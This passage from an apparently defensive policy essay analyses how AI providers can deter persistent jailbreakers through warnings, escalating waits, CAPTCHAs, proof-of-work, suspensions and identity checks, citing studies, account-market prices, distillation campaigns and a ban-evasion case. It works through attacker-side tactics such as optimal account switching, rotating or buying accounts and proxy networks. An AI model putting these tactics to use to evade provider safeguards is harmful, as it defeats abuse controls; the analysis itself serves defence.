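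Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the agency was also visiting potential offenders at home during that period, so the visits may have caused some or all of the change. A visit proves that the police know who someone is. A warning attached to a user's own account proves less than that, but more than an advert, which proves only that Google knows what someone searched for.

Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, using countries without adverts for comparison. Five had no statistically significant effect. Attacks rose by about 30% during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36% during the Portuguese one. These results look more like noise than a reliable effect, although the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. For example, the researchers estimated a 27% fall in Denmark but couldn't rule out chance.

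The study also grouped attacks by the victim's country, while the adverts reached people according to where they searched. In the records of one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

### Which jailbreakers the studies could inform

The studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | People warned | What could identify them | Outcome |
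|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | Intruders, possibly including bots | Very little | Same number of intrusions, but shorter |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Users who regularly posted hateful language | An account, often partly anonymous | Hateful share of tweets down 10% for a week |
| Prichard and colleagues (2021) | Visitors who clicked an advert | An IP address | Attempts to enter down from 73% to 48% with the best warning |
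| Scanlan and colleagues | People searching for abuse material | Mostly a browser session | Fewer such searches over time, with no earlier baseline |
| Collier and colleagues | People searching for attack services | Little beyond an IP address | UK attacks stopped rising, but later campaigns had mixed results |

The visitors in Prichard's trials resemble a curious user who has just read about a jailbreak and wants to see what happens. They had put in almost no effort and could turn back without losing anything. The Twitter users are closer to hobbyists, who have an established habit and an account they may value. A provider should expect warnings to have a smaller effect on hobbyists, and that effect to fade soon. The police adverts could inform a campaign aimed at people searching for ready-made jailbreaks.

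The intruders on decoy computers are the study subjects closest to paid criminals, although nobody knows how many were criminals or how many were automated programs. None of the studies looked separately at anyone like a lone actor seeking a weapon.

A curious user may learn from a warning that jailbreaking is against the rules and that the provider keeps records. A paid team already knows both and learns only which account to abandon. This is one reason a provider might conceal detection.

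An average result can hide this difference. Suppose a provider warns 1,000 accounts, of which 950 belong to curious users who each make ten harmful requests a month and 50 belong to paid teams, the most determined attackers, that each make 200. If the warning stops 40% of the curious users and none of the teams, 38% of the accounts stop, but harmful requests fall by only 19%.

### Writing the warning

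Providers should usually warn users privately. Yildirim and colleagues sent their warnings publicly because Twitter wouldn't let them message most users privately, and they worried about the harm to people Twitter had suspended by mistake. Chatbot conversations are already private, so a provider can give the warning there. Publicising it would embarrass innocent users and might give a hobbyist something to boast about.

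General notices, such as a line in the usage policy or an advert, can reach people before their first violation. They require no evidence against anyone, but they are easy to ignore. A notice about the user's own activity is harder to ignore, and it gives an honest user a specific claim to dispute.

The fading effects on Twitter and Pornhub are a reason to warn more than once, but repeating the same text after every refusal would probably teach users to click past it. The provider could send a new warning whenever the next consequence changes. If a threatened restriction never arrives, the user has good reason to disbelieve the next warning.

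Deciding how much to disclose about the trigger is harder for a warning than for a ban, because the user still has an account on which to test what he has learned. As with a ban notice, the provider can name the type of activity without quoting the request. It should also avoid telling him that he has three violations left, because he would then know he could try three more times without a sanction.

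After Daniel has asked for the password stealer in four different wordings, the provider might send him this:

> On 14 March you asked several times for a program that collects other people's saved passwords. Our rules don't allow this without the owners' permission. Your account still works normally. If we confirm another request like this in the next 30 days, we will turn off advanced help with computer security for 24 hours. If you have permission to do this work, or think we have made a mistake, you can reply, and a member of our staff will read your explanation. You can also apply for verified access for security research.

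The date and description show Daniel that the provider has noticed a particular activity and let him recognise it. Mentioning permission corrects a possible misunderstanding. If he is testing his own laptop, he now knows that the provider didn't know it was his.

The reassurance about his account is meant for people like the frightened callers to the reThink helpline. It also makes the threat easier to believe, since the message doesn't exaggerate what has happened so far. The next consequence is small and specific, and the provider can carry it out automatically. The word "confirm" commits the provider to checking the next flag before it acts, so another mistaken refusal doesn't lead straight to a restriction. The message doesn't mention the police because the provider doesn't intend to call them over this request.

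Daniel can reply to the warning. Anthropic similarly gives users an email address for disputing warnings and asks them to describe their situation. The link to verified access gives Daniel a legitimate way to continue, much as the pages behind the police adverts suggested lawful alternatives in cybersecurity. The polite tone follows the most successful Twitter message, but the evidence for that wording is weak, and the main reason to be polite is that some recipients will be innocent.

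## Slowing users with rate limits, CAPTCHAs and computing costs

If Daniel ignores the warning, the provider can make him wait before each new attempt, solve a puzzle or spend computing power. A user flagged by mistake is then slowed down but keeps their account.

The simplest way to slow users is a fixed limit, such as forty messages every three hours. It caps how fast one account can search for a jailbreak, but it also counts harmless messages, so it slows a student revising for an exam more than a jailbreaker whose twenty attempts in an evening might never reach the limit. A provider can target jailbreakers better by counting only refused requests and making each wait longer than the last.

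### Waits that double

Suppose a jailbreaker must wait one minute after the first refusal, and each further refusal doubles the wait. Twenty attempts on one account would require 2¹⁹ − 1 minutes of waiting, or about a year. But a new account starts with no wait, so the jailbreaker will switch as soon as opening one is easier than waiting.

Let K again be the price of a new account, and value Daniel's time at $20 an hour, or a third of a dollar a minute. If he drops each account after n failures, he sits through n − 1 waits, because he has left before the last one matters. Those waits add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 minutes, so each failure costs him

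[K + (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) / 3] / n

| Failures before switching | Total wait | Cost per failure, new account $2 | Cost per failure, new account $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $2.00 | $200.00 |
| 2 | 1 minute | $1.17 | $100.17 |
| 3 | 3 minutes | **$1.00** | $67.00 |
| 4 | 7 minutes | $1.08 | $50.58 |
| 7 | 63 minutes | $3.29 | $31.57 |
| 8 | 127 minutes | $5.54 | **$30.29** |
| 9 | 255 minutes | $9.67 | $31.67 |

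With $2 accounts, Daniel does best to abandon each one after three failures, having spent $2 on the account and $1 worth of time. With $200 accounts, he does best to put up with two hours of waiting and leave after eight failures. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, he can average these losses over the failures and use the earlier formula to estimate his spending before his first success, which is roughly $100 with $2 accounts and $3,000 with $200 accounts.

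No schedule of waits can push the cost of a failure above the price of an account, because Daniel can always abandon the account after one refusal. If the waits started at an hour instead of a minute, he would replace a $2 account after every failure, and his cost per failure would rise only from $1 to $2. With $200 accounts, it would rise from $30.29 to $85.

### Attackers who don't sit and wait

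If Daniel does something else during a two-hour wait, as most people would, the waits do little more than delay him. On a single account, he could make eleven attempts in the first day, but only fourteen by the end of the first week and sixteen by the end of the first month. A hobbyist might well get bored and give up. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon could tolerate the waits, although sixteen attempts are not many.

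He could also rotate between several accounts. Suppose he buys ten and takes a minute to write each message. Any wait of up to eight minutes on one account ends while he is using the other nine, so he can make five attempts on each account without delay. If accounts cost $2, that is fifty attempts for $20, or 40 cents each instead of $1. If they cost $200, rotating ten of them lowers his cost per failure from about $30 to $21, and nearly all of that $21 is the price of the accounts.

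Waiting is practically no burden to someone running an automated attack. A program with a hundred accounts could make 1,100 attempts on the first day under the doubling rule. The provider can reduce that number by applying one wait to all the accounts it has linked, if the links are reliable. Even an imperfect limit gives reviewers time. If it lengthens a search from ten minutes to a week, a human review that takes a day can stop the search before it finishes.

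### How many failures honest users need

Designers of login pages have faced a similar choice for decades. Many login pages lock an account after three wrong passwords. Brostoff and Sasse (2003) urged organisations to reconsider this rule in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*. Users were struggling with a growing number of passwords, which created work for administrators and help desks. Brostoff and Sasse argued that allowing more attempts could make passwords easier to use.

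*You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* tested different lockout thresholds in a simulator that models how people handle passwords and how attackers inside and outside an organisation try to exploit them. It concluded that three attempts "might well be too stringent", though this result depends on how realistic the simulated users and attackers are.

A chatbot provider can safely allow fewer attempts than a service that checks login codes. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a one in 100,000 chance of success, so allowing ten instead of three makes little practical difference. But if one jailbreak attempt in a hundred works, three attempts have about a 3% chance of success and ten have almost a 10% chance.

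Honest users are also harder to recognise. Someone who mistypes a password usually gets it right in the end, which is good evidence that the account is theirs. A nurse whose question the model has wrongly refused has no similar way to show that she is honest. She may rephrase it four times, which makes her look more like an attacker, and under the doubling rule she would have to wait sixteen minutes after the fifth refusal. Starting the waits only after the second or third refusal and resetting them after a quiet day would be kinder, but would give attackers a few extra attempts a day from each account.

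Lockouts also let a stranger lock someone out of their account by deliberately entering wrong passwords. This matters less for chatbots, because the stranger would have to get into the account before they could trigger waits on it. The exception is an account that many people share through the API, where one person's refused requests could slow everyone else down.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

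A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the squares that contain traffic lights. It is meant to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk or making thousands of attempts, so it doesn't stop Daniel while he types his own messages. It also doesn't suit the API, where honest customers send their requests by program.

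Attackers were paying people to solve CAPTCHAs long before AI could do it reliably. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues spent about five months sending puzzles from popular websites to eight commercial solving services. The cheapest charged $1 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and at all but one of the services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct. Competition had cut workers' pay from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less.

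Software could not compete with human CAPTCHA solvers on price. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand. A website could change its puzzle well before then, and workers adapted to new puzzles more easily than software did. Five weeks after Microsoft deployed a puzzle that asked users to tell cats from dogs, one service was offering to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price.

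CAPTCHAs had thus become an expense rather than a barrier, but that expense could still make a low-margin business unprofitable. By one estimate, a spam email earned about a thousandth of a cent. A spammer who paid a tenth of a cent to have a puzzle solved would need to send about a hundred messages from the new webmail account to break even. Motoyama and colleagues suggested that a website could rely on the CAPTCHA up to that point and save more intrusive checks for accounts that sent more messages.

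A jailbreaker's margins are much wider. If each attempt already costs five cents, a tenth of a cent for a CAPTCHA adds 2%.

### Programs that pass more often than people

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
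|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The comparison is rough because other researchers measured the programs in separate experiments. The text scores also understate how well people did. They measure how often participants agreed with each other, and ignoring differences in capitalization raises the range to 73–93%. Even so, people had no clear advantage over the programs on any of these puzzles.

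Some honest users give up rather than solve CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started quit before the end, even though they were being paid to finish. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while filling in forms to create an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who were simply asked to solve them.

Those attacks mostly relied on software built for one kind of puzzle. General-purpose AI models took longer to catch up. The benchmark paper *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI agent tested did far worse. The best agent used OpenAI's o3 model and cost $66.40 for a full run.

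*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. The models reliably solved the types that mainly involve recognising something, about as quickly and cheaply as people do. They had low success rates and a much higher cost per solution on five types, which required them to click on an exact spot, keep track of several objects or count in a cluttered picture. When Wang and colleagues added precise pointing and counting to a puzzle about choosing an animal, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

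That gives website owners a way to design harder puzzles, but probably not for long, because all seven models date from 2025 and newer ones may already have closed the gap. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used puzzle, now costs almost nothing to solve automatically. In *Robot Visions* (2026), free models running on an ordinary computer with no dedicated graphics processor passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions.

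A CAPTCHA that can no longer distinguish people from machines only imposes a small cost, which is highest for honest users. At $20 an hour, a person who takes twenty seconds to solve one spends 11 cents' worth of time. An attacker pays a tenth of a cent at the 2010 rate, or the cost of a little electricity. Showing the puzzle only after a refusal would spare most honest users, but it would still cost an automated attacker almost nothing.

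### Charging in computing power

If charging is the only deterrent left, the provider could require computation from the user's computer instead of money from the user. Camp and Liu (2012), in *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, argue that CAPTCHAs are already a form of "proof of work", though the term usually refers to a calculation. Jakobsson and Juels (1999), in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, define it as a demonstration that someone has performed a certain amount of computation within a specified time.

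In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer has to add characters to a given piece of text until a standard scrambling function, called a hash, turns the result into a number that starts with enough zeros. The computer can only find these characters by trial and error. If the binary number must start with k zeros, this takes 2ᵏ guesses on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server checks the answer with a single calculation. A person only has to wait, and a legitimate program can meet this requirement as easily as a person can, so the method would also work on the API.

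In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a computation for each email sent. A few seconds of computing per email would hardly matter to someone who sends ten a day, but would make sending ten million impractical. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) worked out how hard the computation would have to be to deter bulk senders.

They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and he wants another $1 in profit. If he could charge 0.1 cents per email, as spammers once had, he would need to send 2,000 a day from each machine. Limiting him to that number would take a 43-second puzzle for each email. An honest user's machine sent an average of about 60 emails a day. But the spammer would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times faster, so the puzzles would have to be harder, and an honest user could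 then send only about eight times the average.

Spammers can also steal computing power by taking over other people's computers. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each message's puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds to solve, and honest users could send only about four times the average of 60 emails a day. Sending 60 would keep a computer busy for nearly six hours.

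Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Based on daily totals, the puzzles would have stopped 0.6% or 1.6% of customers from sending some of their usual email, depending on the puzzle's length. But people send email in bursts, while a spammer's machines run all night, so the puzzles would have hindered 5% or 13% of legitimate users when measured by the hour. People probably use chatbots in bursts too, which is a reason to set rate limits by the day where possible.

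### Charging suspicious senders more

Laurie and Clayton assumed that every sender would have to do the same amount of computation per email. Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that the amount could depend on the sender's reputation. In their simpler scheme, a newcomer's computer has to work for 350 seconds per email. After fourteen emails with no sign of spam, the requirement drops to ten seconds, but one flagged message raises it back to 350 for the next fourteen.

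In a simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders spent 52. The simulated filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest email. Honest senders spent 52 seconds instead of ten because there is about a 13% chance that at least one of a person's last fourteen emails was wrongly flagged. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest email, their average would rise to about three minutes.

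The scheme therefore relies on a filter good enough to block nearly all spam without any puzzles. A chatbot provider likewise couldn't require harder puzzles in response to a jailbreak it hadn't detected.

Requiring more computation from newcomers is also easier to justify for email than for chatbots. Liu and Camp cite an industry estimate that over 95% of messages from previously unseen internet addresses were malicious, whereas most new chatbot users are presumably curious. Under the scheme, a newcomer's computer would need 82 minutes of work to get through the first fourteen messages. That would also slightly increase the computation attackers need for each new account.

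Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed a gentler version that requires a calculation only for messages a filter already suspects, without tracking the sender's history. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, was using it in 2004 to reduce false positives instead of requiring it from everyone. A chatbot provider could let users complete a calculation to skip a wait after a borderline refusal. Attackers would do this too, so it would suit only requests where a few extra attempts do little harm.

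The main problem with all these schemes is that computing is cheap. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day, 350 seconds on one machine costs 0.4 cents. That is enough to ruin a spammer who earns 0.1 cents per email, but it would add less than a tenth to the cost of a five-cent jailbreak attempt. The random search for jailbreaks described earlier, which made 8,000 requests per domain, would cost an extra $32 per domain. A calculation would have to occupy the machine for 200 days to cost as much as losing a $200 account.

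Proof-of-work would delay honest users with slow devices more than those with fast ones. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, notes that work taking twenty seconds on a fast computer of the time could take several minutes on an older one and be infeasible on a smartphone. Puzzles that depend on memory speed reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

Liu and Camp tested proof of work that varied with a sender's reputation only in simulations. Liu acknowledged in 2007 that email services had not widely adopted any form of proof of work against spam.

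### Charging people who copy a model

Model extraction is a problem closer to jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. To deter it, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, made users complete a calculation before they could read each answer, and made the calculation harder for users who seemed to be extracting more information than usual.

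To measure how much information each query reveals, as many as 250 separate models, trained on the original model's training data, vote on it. A query reveals more when the vote is split than when nearly all the models agree. The system adds up each user's total and compares it with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The time needed for the calculation the user must complete grows exponentially with the difference.

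The table gives their results for a model that recognises handwritten digits. The last column is the accuracy of a copy trained on that model's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
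| Attacker with computer-generated images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Attacker with real images of digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The attacker with unrelated photographs took almost 300 times as long, while an honest user lost ten seconds. On two other sets of images, the honest user's time rose by 3% and 23%. But the attacker with real digits made the best copy, and his time rose by only 14%, the same proportion as the honest user's, because his queries looked normal. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such images may be hard to collect.

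A jailbreaker who splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts has the same advantage. The experiment also defined honest users as people who send the kind of images the model was trained on. Someone with an unusual but legitimate purpose would have to do more computing, just as a security researcher is flagged more often than other customers. At Laurie and Clayton's price, 5.9 hours on one computer would cost only about 25 cents.

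An attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts so that no account's total looks suspicious. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the computation required for each query separately, so that using more accounts would not reduce the total, but they leave building and testing this to future work. It would not help against the attacker who sends real digits, since each of his queries already looks ordinary.

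## Suspending accounts and making return expensive

If waits and puzzles become more trouble than getting a new account, Daniel can abandon the old one. The difficulty and expense of getting a new account therefore limit how much these milder measures can deter him, and also determine how much a suspension hurts him.

A suspension takes away access to the model, any prepaid credit or subscription, and often the saved conversations and files. The user also loses the months of ordinary use or the verified status that made the provider less suspicious of the account. A novelist with three years of drafts in her account may value them more than everything else she loses. If Daniel opened his account last week to get a password stealer, it contains nothing he would miss, and he loses only the money and effort it takes to open another.

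Returning after a suspension can take very little effort. According to OpenAI's help page *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer asks for a phone number when someone opens an account or uses ChatGPT, only when they create their first API key. If OpenAI suspended Daniel's free account, he would need an email address and a few minutes to open another, unless the company recognised him.

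### What sellers charge for an account

Attackers who need many accounts often buy them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues ordered more than 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day, and no seller's price rose by more than three cents during the study.

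Checks at registration raised the price of accounts. Those with a confirmed email address cost an average of 4.7 cents, compared with 3 cents for those without. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents, or for 45 cents to $1.50 with a verified phone number, though the researchers couldn't check that these were genuine. Sellers also offered accounts they had registered months earlier, because Twitter disabled older accounts only on stronger evidence.

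Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered. Thomas and colleagues immediately ordered another 14,067, and 90% of them didn't work. Two weeks later, 54% of a further order didn't work. The sellers hardly changed their prices, so at four cents an account, each working account would have cost a buyer about 40 cents just after Twitter acted and 9 cents two weeks later.

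Few innocent users seem to have suffered. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked Twitter for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. The detector relied on signs of automated registration, such as patterns in account names, and not on what the accounts posted. An AI provider could find mass-produced accounts in a similar way, with far fewer mistakes than it would make by judging people's requests, but it would miss an account that Daniel had opened by hand.

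Google tried making new accounts harder to create. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month study of phone-verified Google accounts. The market price of these accounts fell by 30% to 40% after sellers found cheap sources of phone numbers. The slides for the same study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, give prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. In January, Google blocked some heavily abused numbers and let many others verify only one account each. The price then returned to its earlier level.

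By April the sellers had started to adapt. One phone carrier had supplied the numbers for 80% of the accounts the researchers bought earlier, but only 12% of a new batch, and some of the replacement numbers came from services that hadn't appeared in the data before. Google's measures had clearly disrupted the sellers, but it is uncertain how long the higher price lasted.

The two cases suggest that a provider should do more than delete accounts in bulk. Twitter deleted the sellers' stock, which caused buyers trouble for weeks, but list prices barely moved because sellers could replace the accounts at the old cost. Google raised the cost of making each account, and the price rose.

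The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index provides more recent data on what sellers charge to get past text-message checks on more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
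| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Shopify and Grindr, worldwide | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. The real cost can exceed the list price because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

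The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the companies whose verifications are for sale, and puts the typical price across all platforms at about 50 cents. That is well below $2, the lower account price in the earlier calculations. With the same invented success and suspension rates, replacing accounts at the American price of 26 cents would raise Daniel's expected spending before a first success from $5 to only about $10, while the Japanese price would raise it to about $103.

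A phone number's country matters only if the provider displays it or restricts which countries it accepts. Before national elections, verification prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another. Chatbot accounts can be used the same way, so a provider that accepts numbers from everywhere gets little protection from strict rules in Japan.

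### Payment, phone, device and identity checks

Because a phone check adds little on its own, a provider may want to combine it with other checks. Each check ties an account to something that is hard for the user to replace, but it also excludes or exposes some honest people.

Requiring a payment card links each account to a customer whom a bank has usually identified, and lets the provider notice when many accounts share one card. But it would end free access for people without a card, including many teenagers, and would attach a billing name to conversations that users may consider private. Criminals can also pay with stolen cards, and blocking a stolen card punishes its owner.

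Phone numbers have similar problems on a smaller scale. In countries that register SIM cards to named people, a number can connect someone's questions about their health or politics to their legal identity. Limiting each number to one account, as Google did with some carriers, is hard on families that share a phone. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so an honest new user might get a number that the provider has blocked.

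Device checks are meant to recognise the computer or phone itself. They don't slow honest users down, and a new laptop costs far more than a new phone number. But users may not know that the provider is tracking their device, and a ban on one library computer could lock out everyone who uses it. These checks also don't suit the API, where requests come from customers' servers.

Identity documents are the hardest to replace. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical provider that checks identity so that a banned novice will struggle to open another account and will probably attract suspicion by trying. They propose measuring the difficulty of getting a new account separately from the difficulty of jailbreaking. Testers looking for jailbreaks keep their accounts, but the provider adds a time penalty whenever it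 would have banned them. A second team sets the length of the penalty by trying to get past the identity check, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to test.

Collecting passports has serious drawbacks for honest users. A thief who broke into the provider's systems could take both the passports and people's most personal conversations. People without valid documents could not use the service. The check also doesn't guarantee that the person using the account is the person who passed it. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name verification.

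Stricter checks also make existing accounts more attractive to steal. If creating a verified account would cost Daniel $200 but a thief will sell him a stolen one for $20, he can replace his suspended account for $20, and the next suspension falls on the victim. *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, an expert report hosted by the British regulator Ofcom, recommends multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity beyond the password. Multi-factor login can greatly reduce such thefts, but it adds some friction for honest users.

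A provider can require a passport check only for its most dangerous capabilities, so that most customers don't need one. For biology, it could leave hazardous material out of its general model's training data and offer a second model, trained on that material, to customers who have verified their identity. Charging more for the second model would help pay for human review and encourage customers to use the general model for everything else.

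A detector that flags 5% of harmful answers, as in the earlier example, would be 99.4% likely to catch someone who needed 100 answers to build a biological weapon. If the provider reliably checked identities, a ban would end his access, and the provider could give his name to the police. Otherwise, he could return after each ban and get all 100 answers for the price of about five accounts.

This deterrent depends on the attacker needing many answers, which both OpenAI and Anthropic assume about biological weapons. Even then, if 200 people tried, about one would probably get through. The threat of a ban could also drive away honest customers. A biology student who worries that a question about viruses might get her banned has a reason to choose a competitor with looser rules, so a company that acts alone may lose business.

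### Well-funded campaigns with thousands of accounts

Identity checks on individuals are less effective against an organisation that can pay other people to supply its accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions.

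Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers reached it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Account prices alone would not have stopped this. At $2 each, the 24,000 accounts would have cost $48,000. Even at $200 each, they would have cost $4.8 million, or about 30 cents per exchange. An AI developer might gladly pay that for training data it would need much longer to produce on its own.

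The scale did leave evidence. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and that it traced some of them to individual researchers. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that the bans had not seriously disrupted its access.

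Copying a model differs from jailbreaking it because most of the requests are harmless on their own, so refusing them would make no sense. The copying campaigns are still good evidence of what a state-backed team of jailbreakers could afford. Against such a team, a provider gains more from finding the whole network of accounts than from charging more for each one.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes fraudsters exploit most often. This complicates the case for giving vetted researchers easier access, because the programmes that protect honest researchers from mistaken suspensions are also among the first places an organised attacker will look for accounts.

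### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral.

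After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) presents the second account as a way around the ban, although O'Leary's letter does not say when the attacker opened it.

Her use of ChatGPT after the ban is still in dispute. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a media report that the chatbot advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If any of those conversations took place after June 2025, they must have been on an account that OpenAI hadn't banned.

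People suing the company also reject its account of the referral decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has tested those claims yet. British Columbia's government was planning its own legal action in July, Strickland (2026) reported in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, The Canadian Press (2026) reported.

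Even in OpenAI's version of events, the ban removed one account but did not keep her off the service, and it gave the police no information. A referral might have led someone to visit her, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's referral criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger its automated system.

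OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the company's policy on bans. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

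Looser criteria for referral will send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's page critical of the company, reports OpenAI's earlier concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. The concern is reasonable. If OpenAI had passed every flag in the earlier base-rate example to the police, officers would have visited twelve or thirteen innocent people for each attacker. Human review should lower that ratio, but reviewers see only a conversation, and a violent story can look much like a plan.

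The policy also leaves most persistent jailbreakers with little to fear from the police, because it concerns threats to people's safety. Daniel's password stealer threatens people's bank accounts, so a ban is the worst he can expect from a provider unless it also refers serious fraud and hacking to the police.

### Where suspended users go

If the ban keeps Daniel out, he may take his request to another company. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement for decades, mostly with measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder in a particular place.

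*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, target or method. It had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime that the measure had not targeted fell. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare gains with losses. In those studies, when crime moved to nearby areas, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the reduction.

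Burglars may give up because the next neighbourhood is unfamiliar or far away, but Daniel can open another chatbot in a few seconds, so displacement is probably more common among jailbreakers. The unexpected benefits could still carry over. If he doesn't know whether companies share information about banned users, he may be more cautious with all of them.

A closer comparison is the market for booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examines an international police operation that began seizing booters' websites in December 2022. About half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did all of those seized in the second wave, typically within two days. Yet the sites that returned under new addresses lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. They still had their software but had lost much of the reputation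 that attracted customers.

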